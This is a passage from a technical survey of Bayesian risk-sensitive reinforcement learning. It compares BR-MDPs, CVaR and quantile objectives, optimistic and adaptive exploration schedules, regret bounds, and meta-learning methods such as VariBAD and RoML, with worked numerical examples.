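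The sum averages over possible next states for one T. The risk measure ρ then applies to the values of this sum across the posterior over T. Song and colleagues use a quantile for ρ, and Wang and Zhou use CVaR.

For the stretch of road that takes 5, 10 or 30 minutes, ρ responds only to uncertainty about the average duration. With counts of 4, 4 and 2, the expected duration is 12 minutes, and the posterior standard deviation of the average is 2.8 minutes. With counts of 40, 40 and 20, this standard deviation falls to 0.9 minutes. A planner that uses the 0.1-quantile then treats the average as roughly 13.2 minutes, so it adds little more than a minute for its uncertainty. It adds no penalty for the variation between single trips, which still have a standard deviation of about 9 minutes.

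The agent keeps its posterior fixed while planning. The Bellman equation treats each step as if a new model were drawn from that same posterior, whatever the agent would have observed by then. After collecting real data, the agent updates the posterior and makes a new plan. If ρ is the average, solving the BR-MDP is the same as planning with the posterior's average transition probabilities.

Because the posterior is fixed, the planner needs only one value for each state, whereas a BAMDP needs one for each combination of state and history. Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges to a unique solution, and there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

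The drawback is that the agent does not anticipate learning. In the five-step example, a planner with a fixed belief never uses the probe at any α, because its plan cannot use the information to improve later steps. With nested CVaR, it stays safe whenever α is below 0.2, like the agent that cannot react to what it sees. At α = 1, the fixed-belief planner tries the unknown action and calculates an expected return of 40. Its actual average return is 44, because it replans after a bad result and stops taking that action.

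### How caution fades with data

Wang and Zhou, and Song and colleagues, calculate how far the BR-MDP's value for a given policy lies from the policy's true value when there are many data. Let n be the number of visits to a state under this policy, and Var the variance of the next state's true value. The average one-step bias is then approximately

quantile: z(α) · √(Var/n)

CVaR: −[f(z(α))/α] · √(Var/n)

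Here z(α) is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and f is its density. Wang and Zhou number their risk levels in the opposite direction, so their level 0.9 is α = 0.1 here, and the CVaR formula includes this conversion. For Var = 1 and α = 0.1, the biases are:

| Visits | 0.1-quantile | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| 400 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| 10,000 | −0.013 | −0.018 |

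Quadrupling the number of visits to a state halves the bias at any level α. The bias is larger in states that the agent rarely visits and in states whose successors differ greatly in value. At α = 0.5, the bias is zero for the quantile but not for CVaR.

The negative sign for CVaR comes from Wang and Zhou's Theorem 1. The expansion they derive from it has a sign error, because it subtracts a term that is already negative, which would make the cautious value too high. That result contradicts both the theorem and their explanation that risk aversion leads to underestimation.

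Small one-step biases add up over a long horizon. If every state has the same bias b, the total is γb/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the 0.1-quantile lowers the value by about 1.15 after 100 visits to each state and by about 0.58 after 400.

The bias keeps the cautious value at or below the true one only on average, although Wang and Zhou write that it ensures this bound. The data also produce a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 visits in the numerical example. In the large-sample approximation, the one-step estimate is above the true value in 10% of data sets with the 0.1-quantile and in about 4% with CVaR.

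The theorems also assume that the number of visits to each state grows in proportion to the total amount of data. Wang and Zhou require independent samples, while Song and colleagues allow data from a single run under the policy. Neither result implies that caution fades for an action the agent has stopped taking, because n stops growing.

### A lower bound and its price

The BR-MDP also gives a usable lower bound for the percentile objective. Song and colleagues prove that, for a problem with S states and a fixed policy, the step quantile should be

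1 − (1 − α)^(1/S)

With a posterior probability of at least 1 − α, the policy's true value is at least as high as the BR-MDP's value in every state. This result assumes independent Dirichlet posteriors for the state-action pairs. In each state, the true average next-state value has a small probability of falling below the chosen quantile. Because the posteriors are independent, the probability that this happens in none of the S states is exactly 1 − α. In that case, the BR-MDP's estimate is not too high at any step, so its total value is not too high either.

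For 90% confidence over ten states, the step quantile is about 0.0105. After 100 visits with Var = 1, using this quantile changes the one-step bias from −0.13 to −0.23. The table shows how the requirement grows with the number of states, using the normal approximation.

| States | Step quantile for 90% confidence | Visits needed for the same bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1× |
| 10 | 0.0105 | 3.2× |
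| 100 | 0.00105 | 5.8× |

The quantile shrinks almost in proportion to the number of states, but the amount of data needed grows much more slowly. In return, the planning problem is tractable, since the planner can maximise the lower bound with the Bellman equation.

The 90% is a probability under the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the model. The bound applies to the policy's average return, so a single run can still end far below it by chance, even if the model is correct.

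### Separate levels for model and chance

A designer who wants caution about both the model and chance can set a separate level for each. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, place one risk measure inside another:

V(s) = max over a of ρ_model[ ρ_chance( R + γV(s′) ) ]

The inner measure applies to the random next state under one transition function, and the outer measure applies to the posterior over transition functions. If the inner measure is the average, this is the BR-MDP. If the agent knows the true transition function, only the nested risk from random transitions remains.

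In the dual form of CVaR, two levels give the adversary two separate budgets. In the earlier taxi example, 20% of days are congested, and a congested day has a 50% chance of a jam. An outer level of 0.2 lets the adversary multiply the probability of congestion by 5, and an inner level of 0.5 lets it double the probability of a jam. The value of the route is then −20, the same as under CVaR of the whole return at α = 0.1. If the designer instead sets the inner level to 1 and keeps the outer level at 0.2, the value is 0, and the objective is risk-neutral about ordinary chance, such as the timing of traffic lights.

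If only 10% of days are congested, the levels 0.2 and 0.5 give a value of 10. CVaR of the whole return at level 0.1 gives 0, because its adversary can use its entire budget on congestion. For a single decision, two levels are therefore never more cautious than a single level equal to their product. Over many steps, Han and colleagues' recursion can be much more cautious because it renews both budgets at every step.

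Their experiments show that the two layers change behaviour in different ways. In one game, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and may bet on whether tossing them all again will produce more heads or fewer. Each coin has a 60% chance of heads. A risk-neutral agent that knows this probability bets unless it sees exactly six heads. An agent that uses CVaR at level 0.5 as the inner measure also declines to bet at five and seven heads, where it would win about 62% to 63% of the time. This caution is permanent because the risk comes from the randomness of the tosses.

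The outer layer matters only while the agent is still learning. In the coin game and an inventory problem, the agent eventually reached the same policy, at nearly the same speed, whether the outer measure was CVaR at level 0.6 or the mean. Han and colleagues then tested the policies from each stage of training in altered environments, for example with the probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.9. The worst cost across these environments was lower with CVaR than with the mean, but all methods performed similarly under the largest changes in the coin game.

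As the posterior settles on the training environment, the outer layer loses its effect, even if the agent will later operate in a different one. Han and colleagues suggest stopping training early to preserve some robustness. That would help only to the extent that the remaining uncertainty happens to cover the difference between the two environments, which the posterior was not designed to represent.

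Another test of the outer layer used historical prices. The agent had sold an option on a Chinese stock index and reduced its risk by adjusting its holding of the index once a month. The comparison method was delta hedging, which uses a standard formula to set the holding so that the effects of small price movements on the option and the holding cancel out. Both learned policies used the mean as the inner measure.

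| Total loss | CSI 300 index | SSE 50 index |
|---|---|---|
| Outer mean | 95.62 | 98.95 |
| Outer CVaR | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Delta hedging | 454.86 | 253.25 |

Both learned policies lost less than delta hedging, but the cautious one lost about four times as much as the risk-neutral one on the first index and almost twice as much on the second. These tests cover only one option on each index over nearly the same year, June 2023 to June 2024, so they cannot show whether caution would have limited the loss in a worse year.

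*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) applies the outer risk measure only once, to the whole problem. Its inner layer is a convex loss function of how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state. This loss can measure, for example, how far the agent's behaviour departs from an expert's. But it captures only part of the risk from chance, because two policies with the same averages get the same loss even if one of them concentrates its visits to dangerous states in a few disastrous runs.

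This objective generally has no Bellman equation, so Wang and colleagues use a policy gradient. With a fixed data set, the method is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with slippery ice, using 50 independently drawn data sets of each size. The main test used the ordinary expected cost as its loss, so it examined caution about the model alone. Their risk levels are reversed, so the table converts them.

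| Planner | Average cost with 5 data points | Average cost with 50 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate of the model | 37.06 | 33.34 |
| Worst case near that estimate (best of three settings) | 35.22 | 32.86 |
| Posterior, α = 1 | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| Posterior, α = 0.5 | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| Posterior, α = 0.1 | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| True model known | 32.50 | 32.50 |

With five data points, using the whole posterior without any risk aversion accounts for about three quarters of the improvement from the first row to α = 0.1. Risk aversion accounts for the rest and also made very poor results rarer. With 50 data points, risk aversion has little left to improve.

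The cautious planner had the lowest average cost in these tests, even though no policy can beat an exact solution for α = 1 on average over environments drawn from the posterior. The tests all used the same true environment, in which cautious behaviour may have suited the task, and the policy gradient may also have missed the best policy for α = 1. The result shows that caution about the model need not raise the average cost in a particular environment, but a designer cannot count on this in others.

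## Online learning that starts cautious and becomes exploratory

A BR-MDP planner does not anticipate learning, and if it is also cautious, it tends to avoid the actions it has the least data on. Most learning theory favors the opposite approach, optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried. When the agent tries such an action, it either benefits because the action is good or gets data that correct the overestimate.

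Cautious and optimistic planners adjust their value estimates in opposite directions. Suppose an agent has tried an action 20 times, and the value of the next state has a variance of 1. A planner that uses the 0.1-quantile of the posterior lowers its estimate of the average next-state value by about 0.29, and one that uses the 0.9-quantile raises it by the same amount. More data would shrink both adjustments, but only the optimistic one encourages the agent to collect that data.

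Song and colleagues give an example of how a fixed level of caution can reduce an agent's return. A safe action gives a reward of c at every step. A second action gives no reward, but leads to a state where the agent learns whether the environment is good or bad. From there, a third action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. With γ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and both environments equally likely, an agent that investigates before choosing has an expected discounted return of 6.3, compared with 5 for always taking the safe action. But a planner that uses any fixed quantile up to 0.5 always takes the safe action, like the agent with α = 0.1 in the five-step example. If the environment is good, its regret grows by 3.1 at every step.

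### Optimism in EUBRL

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, present a recent Bayesian form of optimism. Earlier methods typically add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee object that this estimate is itself unreliable when data are scarce, and that even small errors in it can spread through the value function and cause unnecessary exploration. Their method uses a weighted average instead:

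(1 − P) · r + P · E

Here r is the posterior mean reward of an action, E measures the epistemic uncertainty about the action's rewards and transitions, and P is E divided by E's maximum value. The agent plans with this reward and the posterior mean transition probabilities, acts, updates its belief and plans again.

Suppose E is 10/√n after n visits and the estimated reward is 0.5.

| Visits | Weight P | Weighted reward | Reward with E added as a bonus |
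|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The exploratory part, P · E, shrinks as 1/n, whereas the added bonus shrinks only as 1/√n, so the agent starts exploiting what it has learned much sooner.

With S states, A actions and T steps, Ma and Lee prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as T grows. No algorithm can improve on this order when T is large. They also prove a nearly optimal bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than a given amount worse than the best one.

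These guarantees do not protect the agent from a bad first try. At maximum uncertainty, P equals 1, so the estimated reward has no weight. Even if the prior predicts a low immediate reward for an untried action, the agent ignores that prediction until it has some data.

### Exploration through sampling

Wang and Zhou keep a cautious objective and get exploration from random sampling. At the start of each episode, their agent draws n models from the posterior. It plans by value iteration, scoring each action by the CVaR of its value across the n models. It follows the resulting policy for a fixed number of steps, updates the posterior and draws new models. In the convention used here, n is 1/α rounded up. If 1/α is a whole number, the CVaR is the worst of the n values. At α = 1 the agent draws one model, and the method becomes Thompson sampling.

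In the five-step example, the exploration comes from sampling error. The bad environment has a probability of 0.1, so an exact planner with α = 0.1 stays safe in every run. The sampling agent draws ten models. In 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰), all ten are good and the agent tries the unknown action. On average, the first try comes in about the third run. With α = 0.01, the agent draws 100 models, and the probability that it tries the action falls to about 1 in 38,000 per run.

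The agent thus explores because its small sample misses the bad environment by chance, and it takes no extra care when this happens. It does not weigh what it could learn against what it could lose. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that a larger sample would estimate CVaR more accurately but could make the agent explore too little.

They prove regret bounds for this kind of sampling in contextual bandits. The agent sees a description of the situation and pulls one of several arms, whose average rewards are linear functions of the description. One bound is on the agent's regret relative to the arm with the best CVaR under the current posterior. It grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and roughly in proportion to 1/α as α falls.

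The other bound compares the agent with the arm that is truly best. It also grows as √T up to logarithms, but it contains the factor 19.3^(1 + 1/α). (Wang and Zhou summarise the growth as e^(1/α), although the base in their theorem is 4√π · e, or about 19.3.) Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies this factor by about 19 billion because, as in the five-step example, the probability that all n draws favour an arm falls exponentially with n. The theorem also requires the agent to sample from a much wider distribution than its posterior. In the experiments, this wider sampling made the agent explore too aggressively and raised its regret considerably.

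Wang and Zhou have no regret bound for the sampling algorithm in full reinforcement learning, but they prove one of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a variant that adds an exploration bonus to the cautious estimate. With 16 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.8, α = 0.1, 100,000 steps and 95% confidence, the bonus exceeds the highest possible value of any state until the agent has tried an action more than 18,000 times in that state. All estimates start at this highest value, so caution does not affect them until then. Song and colleagues criticise such bonuses because they are largest early in learning, when caution matters most.

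### When caution pays in Frozen Lake

Wang and Zhou tested the sampling algorithm on a 16-square Frozen Lake grid with four holes. An agent that falls into a hole can try to move out, but does not know its chance of success. They compared four values of α over 500 runs each.

| Chance of leaving a hole per attempt | Average number of attempts | α with the lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
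| 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 |

Agents with α = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 all had lower regret than Thompson sampling. Greater caution helped when holes were hard to leave. When they were easy to leave, a fall did little harm, and the agent learned from it that holes were not very dangerous. To choose the best α in advance, a designer would therefore need to know the probability that the agent is trying to learn.

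More caution also requires more computation, because the agent has to draw more models. A run took about 10 seconds with Thompson sampling, 34 seconds with α = 0.1 and 253 seconds with α = 0.01.

The best α also depends on how long the agent has been learning. In a bandit test with ten arms, the agent with α = 0.1 had the lowest cumulative regret after about 50,000 rounds, but the highest after 200,000.

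### A quantile level that changes with experience

Song and colleagues therefore let the level of caution vary over time and between actions. Their algorithm, the adaptive quantile BR-MDP, works as follows:

1. The agent divides its experience into pseudo-episodes. After each step, the current pseudo-episode continues with probability γ, so with γ = 0.9 its average length is ten steps.
2. At the start of pseudo-episode k, the agent updates its Dirichlet posterior with all the transitions it has observed.
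3. It gives every pair of a state and an action its own quantile level, max(1 − δ · r · g, floor). Here r is the number of visits to the pair divided by the average over all pairs, with unvisited pairs counted as visited once, and g = ln(2k)/√k.
4. It solves the BR-MDP with these quantile levels.
5. It follows the resulting policy until the next pseudo-episode begins.

The expected sum of undiscounted rewards over a pseudo-episode of random length equals the discounted return, so the agent can replan at the start of each pseudo-episode instead of after every step.

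Quantile levels below 0.5 make the agent cautious, and higher levels make it optimistic. The designer sets the maximum caution with the floor, and δ determines how long that caution lasts.

With δ = 1, a pair with an average number of visits is at the floor at k = 4. Its level rises to about 0.47 at k = 100 and 0.90 at k = 10,000. A pair with a fifth of the average visits is already at about 0.89 at k = 100. Suppose the first pair has 100 visits, the second has 20, and the next state's value has a variance of 1 for both. If both were at a floor of 0.2, the planner would lower its estimates of their next-state values by about 0.08 and 0.19. At their actual levels for k = 100, the first adjustment almost disappears and the second becomes a bonus of 0.28.

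The experiments used δ = 5 or 10, which makes the caution last much longer. With δ = 10 and a floor of 0.2, a pair with an average number of visits leaves the floor only after about 17,000 pseudo-episodes. A run on Frozen Lake lasted 4,500 steps, or about 900 pseudo-episodes, so such pairs stayed at the floor throughout. Even at the end, only pairs with less than about a fifth of the average visits were above 0.5, although an action the agent had never tried could pass that level after about 600 steps. At these settings, the algorithm stays cautious about familiar actions and is optimistic about neglected ones, rather than gradually becoming bolder everywhere.

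### Two regret bounds

Song and colleagues bound the algorithm's Bayesian regret, which is its average regret over environments drawn from the prior. This is a weaker kind of guarantee than Ma and Lee's, which holds with high probability in any one environment. Compared with the best policy for the true environment, the regret is at most of order

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)² + δSA√T/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the floor. The proof relies on optimism. With a probability of at least 1 − δSA · g, the planner's estimate is at least as high as the true optimal value in every state. In that case, the regret is no larger than the amount by which the planner overestimates its own policy, and this amount shrinks as visits accumulate. The second term covers the cases where the planner is too pessimistic. Song and colleagues chose the form of g so that the total from these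 cases grows only as √T, up to logarithms.

The second bound uses a cautious benchmark, the best value in a BR-MDP in which every pair is at the floor. It is also of order √T up to logarithms, and does not depend on δ. By the most cautious standard in the schedule, the agent's average loss per step from exploring therefore shrinks towards zero.

These bounds describe how regret grows over very long periods and guarantee nothing at the scale of the experiments. For Frozen Lake with δ = 10, the explicit version of the second term in the first bound is about 19.5 million after 4,500 steps, but the regret could not exceed 22,500 even if the agent lost the maximum at every step. The term falls below this trivial maximum, which grows with the number of steps, only after about 25 billion steps. The measured regret was 291 in a test on Frozen Lake without a risky shortcut.

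Song and colleagues suggest δ = 1/√(SA) for users who do not need extra early caution. This makes the first bound comparable to those of leading Bayesian methods, apart from logarithmic factors and its dependence on γ. On Frozen Lake, δ is then 1/8, and the level for a state-action pair with an average number of visits never falls below 0.87. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about such pairs from the start, so a designer cannot have both the best bound and early caution.

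### Results in three kinds of environment

The main baseline is continuing PSRL, a form of Thompson sampling that uses the same pseudo-episodes. Song and colleagues also tested BR-MDPs with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The finite-state tests used 100 runs per method.

RiverSwim tests sustained exploration. The agent starts at one end of a chain of 6 or 10 states. It can collect a reward of 0.005 there, and the large reward is at the other end. The adaptive algorithm reached the far end sooner than PSRL and had lower regret on both chains. On the short chain, the fixed 0.1-quantile kept the agent near the start and had the highest regret of the three fixed levels. On the long chain, all three fixed levels left the agent near the start, and their regret grew almost linearly. Even the roughly neutral 0.5-quantile failed there, so the agent needed some positive incentive to explore beyond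 the removal of caution.

The second environment is a version of Frozen Lake in which exploring can leave the agent stuck. One action is a shortcut towards the goal, but it drops the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, and each attempt to leave a hole succeeds with probability 0.2. PSRL had higher regret than the adaptive algorithm and all three fixed levels, because a single model drawn from the posterior can make the shortcut look much safer than it is. The fixed level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5 and sometimes better than 0.1.

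The adaptive algorithm's policies also generally had the highest 0.1-quantile of average return under the agent's posterior. Song and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness. But each policy's score uses the posterior from that agent's own data, so an agent can also score higher because it has learned more. The reported measures don't include how often the agents fell into holes.

On ordinary Frozen Lake, changing δ had little effect. The final regret fell slightly, from 297 with δ = 5 to 291 with δ = 10 and 288 with δ = 15, although the regret bound grows with δ.

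The third environment is a continuous version of Frozen Lake, in which the agent can stand anywhere on the ice and a neural network estimates the values. The adaptive algorithm again had lower regret than PSRL, the only baseline in this test. It took 21.2 minutes per run, compared with 5.5 for PSRL, mainly because it had to estimate posterior quantiles. Learning was also easier than in the grid version, because the agent was given the form of the transition model, had only three sets of parameters to learn, and could observe whether it had slipped and how far it had tried to move.

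### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

The schedule is most optimistic about the actions the agent has tried least. This optimism suits Frozen Lake, where the agent escapes from a hole after five attempts on average, but it is a poor rule when trying an action once can be irreversible.

Song and colleagues use the following example to justify early caution. A safe action gives a reward of 0.3 at every step. A risky action leads permanently to a state that gives 1 per step or to one that gives −1. With γ = 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for the good outcome, the risky action has an expected discounted return of 5.4, compared with 3 for the safe action. A planner that uses the average therefore chooses the risky action, while a planner that uses the 0.2-quantile chooses the safe one.

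Suppose an agent follows the adaptive schedule in this example, with δ = 10, a floor of 0.2 and two actions in each state. Taking the safe action gives the agent no information about the risky one, so the probability of a bad outcome remains 0.2. But as the agent keeps choosing the safe action, the risky one falls further behind in relative visits. After about 70 steps, the risky action's level rises above the floor and the agent takes it, even though the delay hasn't made a bad outcome any less likely.

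Regret barely reflects such a disaster because Song and colleagues compare the agent's policy with the best policy from its current state, and once the agent is in the bad state, no policy can do better. Entering that state adds 12 to the regret once, but the agent then loses 1.3 on every step compared with staying safe.

Song and colleagues distinguish their work from safe exploration, so they do not claim to solve this problem. A designer could keep certain actions at the floor permanently, but would have to identify them in advance, because the schedule depends only on time and visit counts.

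### Guarantees for the worst runs

A bound on average regret still allows some very bad runs. Regret is never negative, so if its average is B, its average over the worst fraction α of runs can be as high as B/α. For example, if the average is 291, the worst 5% of runs could average 5,820. A high-probability bound that holds with 95% probability places no limit on regret in the other 5% of runs.

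A bound on the CVaR of regret accounts for both the probability and the size of these failures. For Bayesian regret, the worst runs include those where the environment drawn from the prior was unusually difficult and those where the early data were misleading. Any bound B on the average regret implies a CVaR bound of B/α, so analyzing CVaR directly is useful only if it gives a smaller bound. If the CVaR bound grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step eventually becomes small even in the worst fraction α of runs.

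Such a guarantee still limits only the total regret, so a thousand delays that each lose one point count as much as one crash that loses a thousand. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the prior.

Regret also depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is the policy with the highest expected return, and that policy takes the mountain road with its 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, an agent that does the same has no regret, even if it crashes.

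## Approximations with neural networks

Most of the planners described so far count what happened after each action in each state, which only works if the agent keeps returning to the same states. A walking robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its counts would stay at zero or one, and what it learned in one position would not carry over to the next.

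*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis et al., 2019) lists three obstacles to exact Bayes-adaptive planning. First, the designer usually doesn't know the form of the transition and reward functions, so it is unclear which parameters the belief should cover. Second, even if the form is known, computing the posterior is often intractable. Third, even with the correct posterior, the agent would have to plan over every belief it might hold later, which limits tree-search planners such as RA-BAMCP to small problems.

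Neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters, can approximate the belief, the values and the policy. They generalise to states the agent has never visited, but they lack most of the guarantees of exact methods.

### Learning a belief from many tasks

VariBAD uses meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each task is an MDP drawn from a fixed distribution, which serves as the prior. The designer doesn't need a formula for this prior, only a simulator that can produce tasks.

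The agent isn't told which task it faces, but its policy can depend on the history. A history-dependent policy with the highest average return over tasks drawn from the prior is Bayes-optimal by definition. In principle, ordinary training could therefore find it without any explicit planning over beliefs. VariBAD makes this easier by giving the policy a compact belief to work with. It has three parts:

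- The encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. After every step it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian belief about a short vector m that describes the task.
- The decoder predicts the states and rewards of the whole run from m and the agent's actions.
- The policy chooses an action from the current state and the belief about m.

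At each step t, the encoder and decoder train to maximise

E[log p(whole run | m)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

q_t is the belief about m after t steps, and the average is taken over values of m drawn from q_t. The first term is higher when the decoder's predictions are more accurate. The KL divergence in the second term penalizes changes in the belief since the previous step, so the belief should change only as much as the new data justify. The whole run includes the steps after t, which are available because training uses completed runs. The encoder therefore has to learn what the history implies about places the agent has not yet visited.

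In a new task, the networks' parameters stay fixed and the decoder is no longer needed. The agent adapts only by updating its belief, which takes one pass through the encoder per step.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested VariBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent loses 0.1 for each step on an ordinary square, gains 1 for each step on the goal, and returns to the start after every 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically and, from the second episode on, does as well as an agent that was told where the goal is. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling, the form of Thompson sampling that heads for one randomly drawn goal at a time, needed six episodes, partly because it revisited squares it had already checked.

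They also used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for tasks such as making a four-legged robot run in an unknown direction. Of the five methods they compared, only VariBAD and an older recurrent method without a decoder adapted within a single episode. PEARL, which resembles posterior sampling, began to perform well in the third episode. The first episode matters most for safe exploration, because any harm the agent does while identifying its task will have happened before the third.

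The accuracy of VariBAD's learned belief depends on the range of training tasks. In an unfamiliar task, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder to update the belief wrongly and the policy to act poorly on beliefs that did not arise in training. They suggest comparing the decoder's predictions with what happens, since large errors might reveal such a task. VariBAD is also risk-neutral, like the Bayes-optimal policy it approximates.

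### Training for the worst tasks

Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, replace the average over tasks with a CVaR:

max over π of CVaR(α) of E[G(π) | task]

This is the model-only objective that Sharma and colleagues used for a finite list of models, except that tasks replace the models. A driving agent trained this way at α = 0.05 would maximise its average return over the worst 5% of road and weather conditions, but it would not be extra cautious about a rare skid within those conditions.

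The return covers all the agent's episodes in a new task, including the early ones when it is still working out what the task is. The objective therefore discourages harmful exploration in the new task, but it gives no protection during the original training.

Policy gradients are the usual way to optimise such an objective. After each batch of runs, the algorithm makes actions more likely if the return was above a baseline and less likely if it was below. When the objective is the mean, any fixed baseline gives the right update direction on average, and a well-chosen one greatly reduces random error. Advanced algorithms therefore use a learned value estimate as the baseline.

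When training optimizes the CVaR of the whole return, the wrong baseline can reverse the direction of a policy update. Suppose the α-quantile is 0 and the two runs below it returned −20 and −10. If the baseline is the quantile, both returns fall below it, so training makes both runs less likely. If the baseline is −15 instead, the return of −10 is above it, so training makes that run more likely even though it is a bad outcome.

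Greenberg and colleagues prove that CVaR over tasks does not have this problem. An agent's policy can help it avoid a bad run, but has no influence on which task it gets. Within a hard task, a return of −10 is better than −20, so training should encourage the actions that led to it. Their objective therefore works with any fixed baseline, and they can add it to existing meta-learning algorithms.

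Greenberg and colleagues' simplest algorithm, CVaR-ML, still wastes data because it runs the agent on a batch of tasks but trains only on the fraction α with the lowest returns. This makes the variance of the estimated gradient about 1/α times as large as in ordinary training. At α = 0.05, the algorithm discards 95 of every 100 simulated tasks, and the variance is about 20 times as large.

Their solution, Robust Meta RL (RoML), changes which tasks the agent practises on:

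1. It draws tasks from an adjustable distribution, which at first equals the true one.
2. It runs the agent on these tasks and trains on all of them.
3. It selects the tasks with the lowest returns, usually the worst fifth of the batch. If more than a fifth fall below the estimated α-quantile of the true distribution, it selects all of those.
4. It fits the adjustable distribution to the selected tasks and draws the next batch from it.

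Step 3 is there because the worst 5% of a batch may be only one or two tasks, too few to fit a distribution. Repeatedly selecting the worst fifth moves the sampling towards the tail in stages. Because this makes hard tasks more common in the batches, RoML weights each task by its true probability divided by its sampling probability, so that it still estimates the quantile of the true distribution. In the MuJoCo tests, a fifth of every batch came from the true distribution, so the agent kept training on ordinary tasks.

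If the sampling distribution matched the worst fraction α of tasks exactly, the gradient's variance would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, which would make up for the data CVaR-ML wastes. In practice the match is approximate, and RoML gives every sampled task equal weight in training, so it only approximately optimises the CVaR. The quality of the approximation depends on the family of distributions the designer chose. For example, single-peaked distributions cannot represent two separate groups of hard tasks, such as very light and very heavy bodies.

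Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect on a map where a short path crosses an exposed bridge that rain makes slippery. Rain intensity defines the task, and α is 0.01. VariBAD took the bridge and occasionally fell. RoML, built on top of VariBAD, took a longer path around the bridge and achieved a higher CVaR with a similar average return. It also learned much faster than CVaR-ML.

The main tests used simulated robots with 12 kinds of task variation and α = 0.05. For five of these variations, the table gives the average return over all 1,000 test tasks and over the worst 5% of them.

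| Robot and what varies | Worst 5%: VariBAD | Worst 5%: RoML | All tasks: VariBAD | All tasks: RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mass | 1072 | 1259 | 1558 | 1581 |
| Cheetah, mass, head size and damping | 835 | 935 | 1616 | 1582 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −202 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1283 | 1378 | 1645 | 1580 |
| Ant, mass, head size and damping | 1365 | 1368 | 1476 | 1472 |

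RoML had a higher CVaR than its risk-neutral counterpart in all 18 comparisons, 12 with VariBAD and six with PEARL. The largest gain was 17%, when the cheetah's mass varied, and the smallest, from 1140 to 1141, was far smaller than the variation between training runs. The average return rose in five comparisons and fell in the other 13, usually by a few per cent. The humanoid learned to handle a heavy body by leaning forward and letting gravity pull it along.

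CVaR-ML failed on the cheetah tasks. When the cheetah's mass varied, it reached a CVaR of 38, compared with 1072 for the risk-neutral VariBAD. More training did not help, so wasted data cannot fully explain the failure. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that too few tasks were left in each batch to learn from. Training on a fixed set of hard tasks also works poorly, because which tasks are hard changes as the agent improves. A sampler that memorised the worst of the first 100 tasks and kept returning to them did no better than VariBAD in four tests, and clearly worse in two.

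RoML requires control over the training tasks. Greenberg and colleagues point out that this is possible outside simulators too, since someone training a driver can choose which roads to use and when. But an algorithm that selects the roads where the agent does worst would also tend to select those where it has accidents, so I think RoML is best suited to simulators.

### Disagreement between networks and spread within them

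VariBAD's belief covers tasks like those in its training. An agent without such a range of tasks needs another way to identify what it hasn't learned. A common method is to train several networks on the same problem and compare their predictions. If the predictions differ, the data are not sufficient to determine the answer. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the variation is probably due to chance.

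Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, made this separation precise for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their parameters W instead of a single setting. Their networks also take a random number as an extra input, which lets them represent complicated noise, such as outcomes that fall into two separate groups. The variance of a prediction y then has two parts:

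Var(y) = Var over W of E[y | W] + average over W of Var(y | W)

The first term is the disagreement between the networks' mean predictions, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average spread within a single network, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose three equally likely networks predict how long a taxi will take on two roads:

| Road | Mean predictions (minutes) | Standard deviation within each | Disagreement | Spread within |
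|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11, 12, 13 | 6 | 0.7 | 36 |
| Unfamiliar | 6, 12, 18 | 2 | 24 | 4 |

The total variance is higher on the familiar road (36.7 against 28), but more data would barely reduce it. On the unfamiliar road, a few trips could remove most of the uncertainty.

Depeweg and colleagues used a similar separation, based on entropy instead of variance, to decide which data to collect. In one test, the network had to learn the motion of a simulated agent that jumps back to one edge of its world when it crosses the opposite edge. The network predicted new data better when it was trained on data collected where epistemic uncertainty was highest, with an average log-likelihood of 1.18, than where total uncertainty was highest, with 0.57. In another test, where both kinds of uncertainty were high in the same places, the separation made almost no difference. They also derived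 a criterion for reinforcement learning that lets an expert set the aversion to each kind of risk separately.

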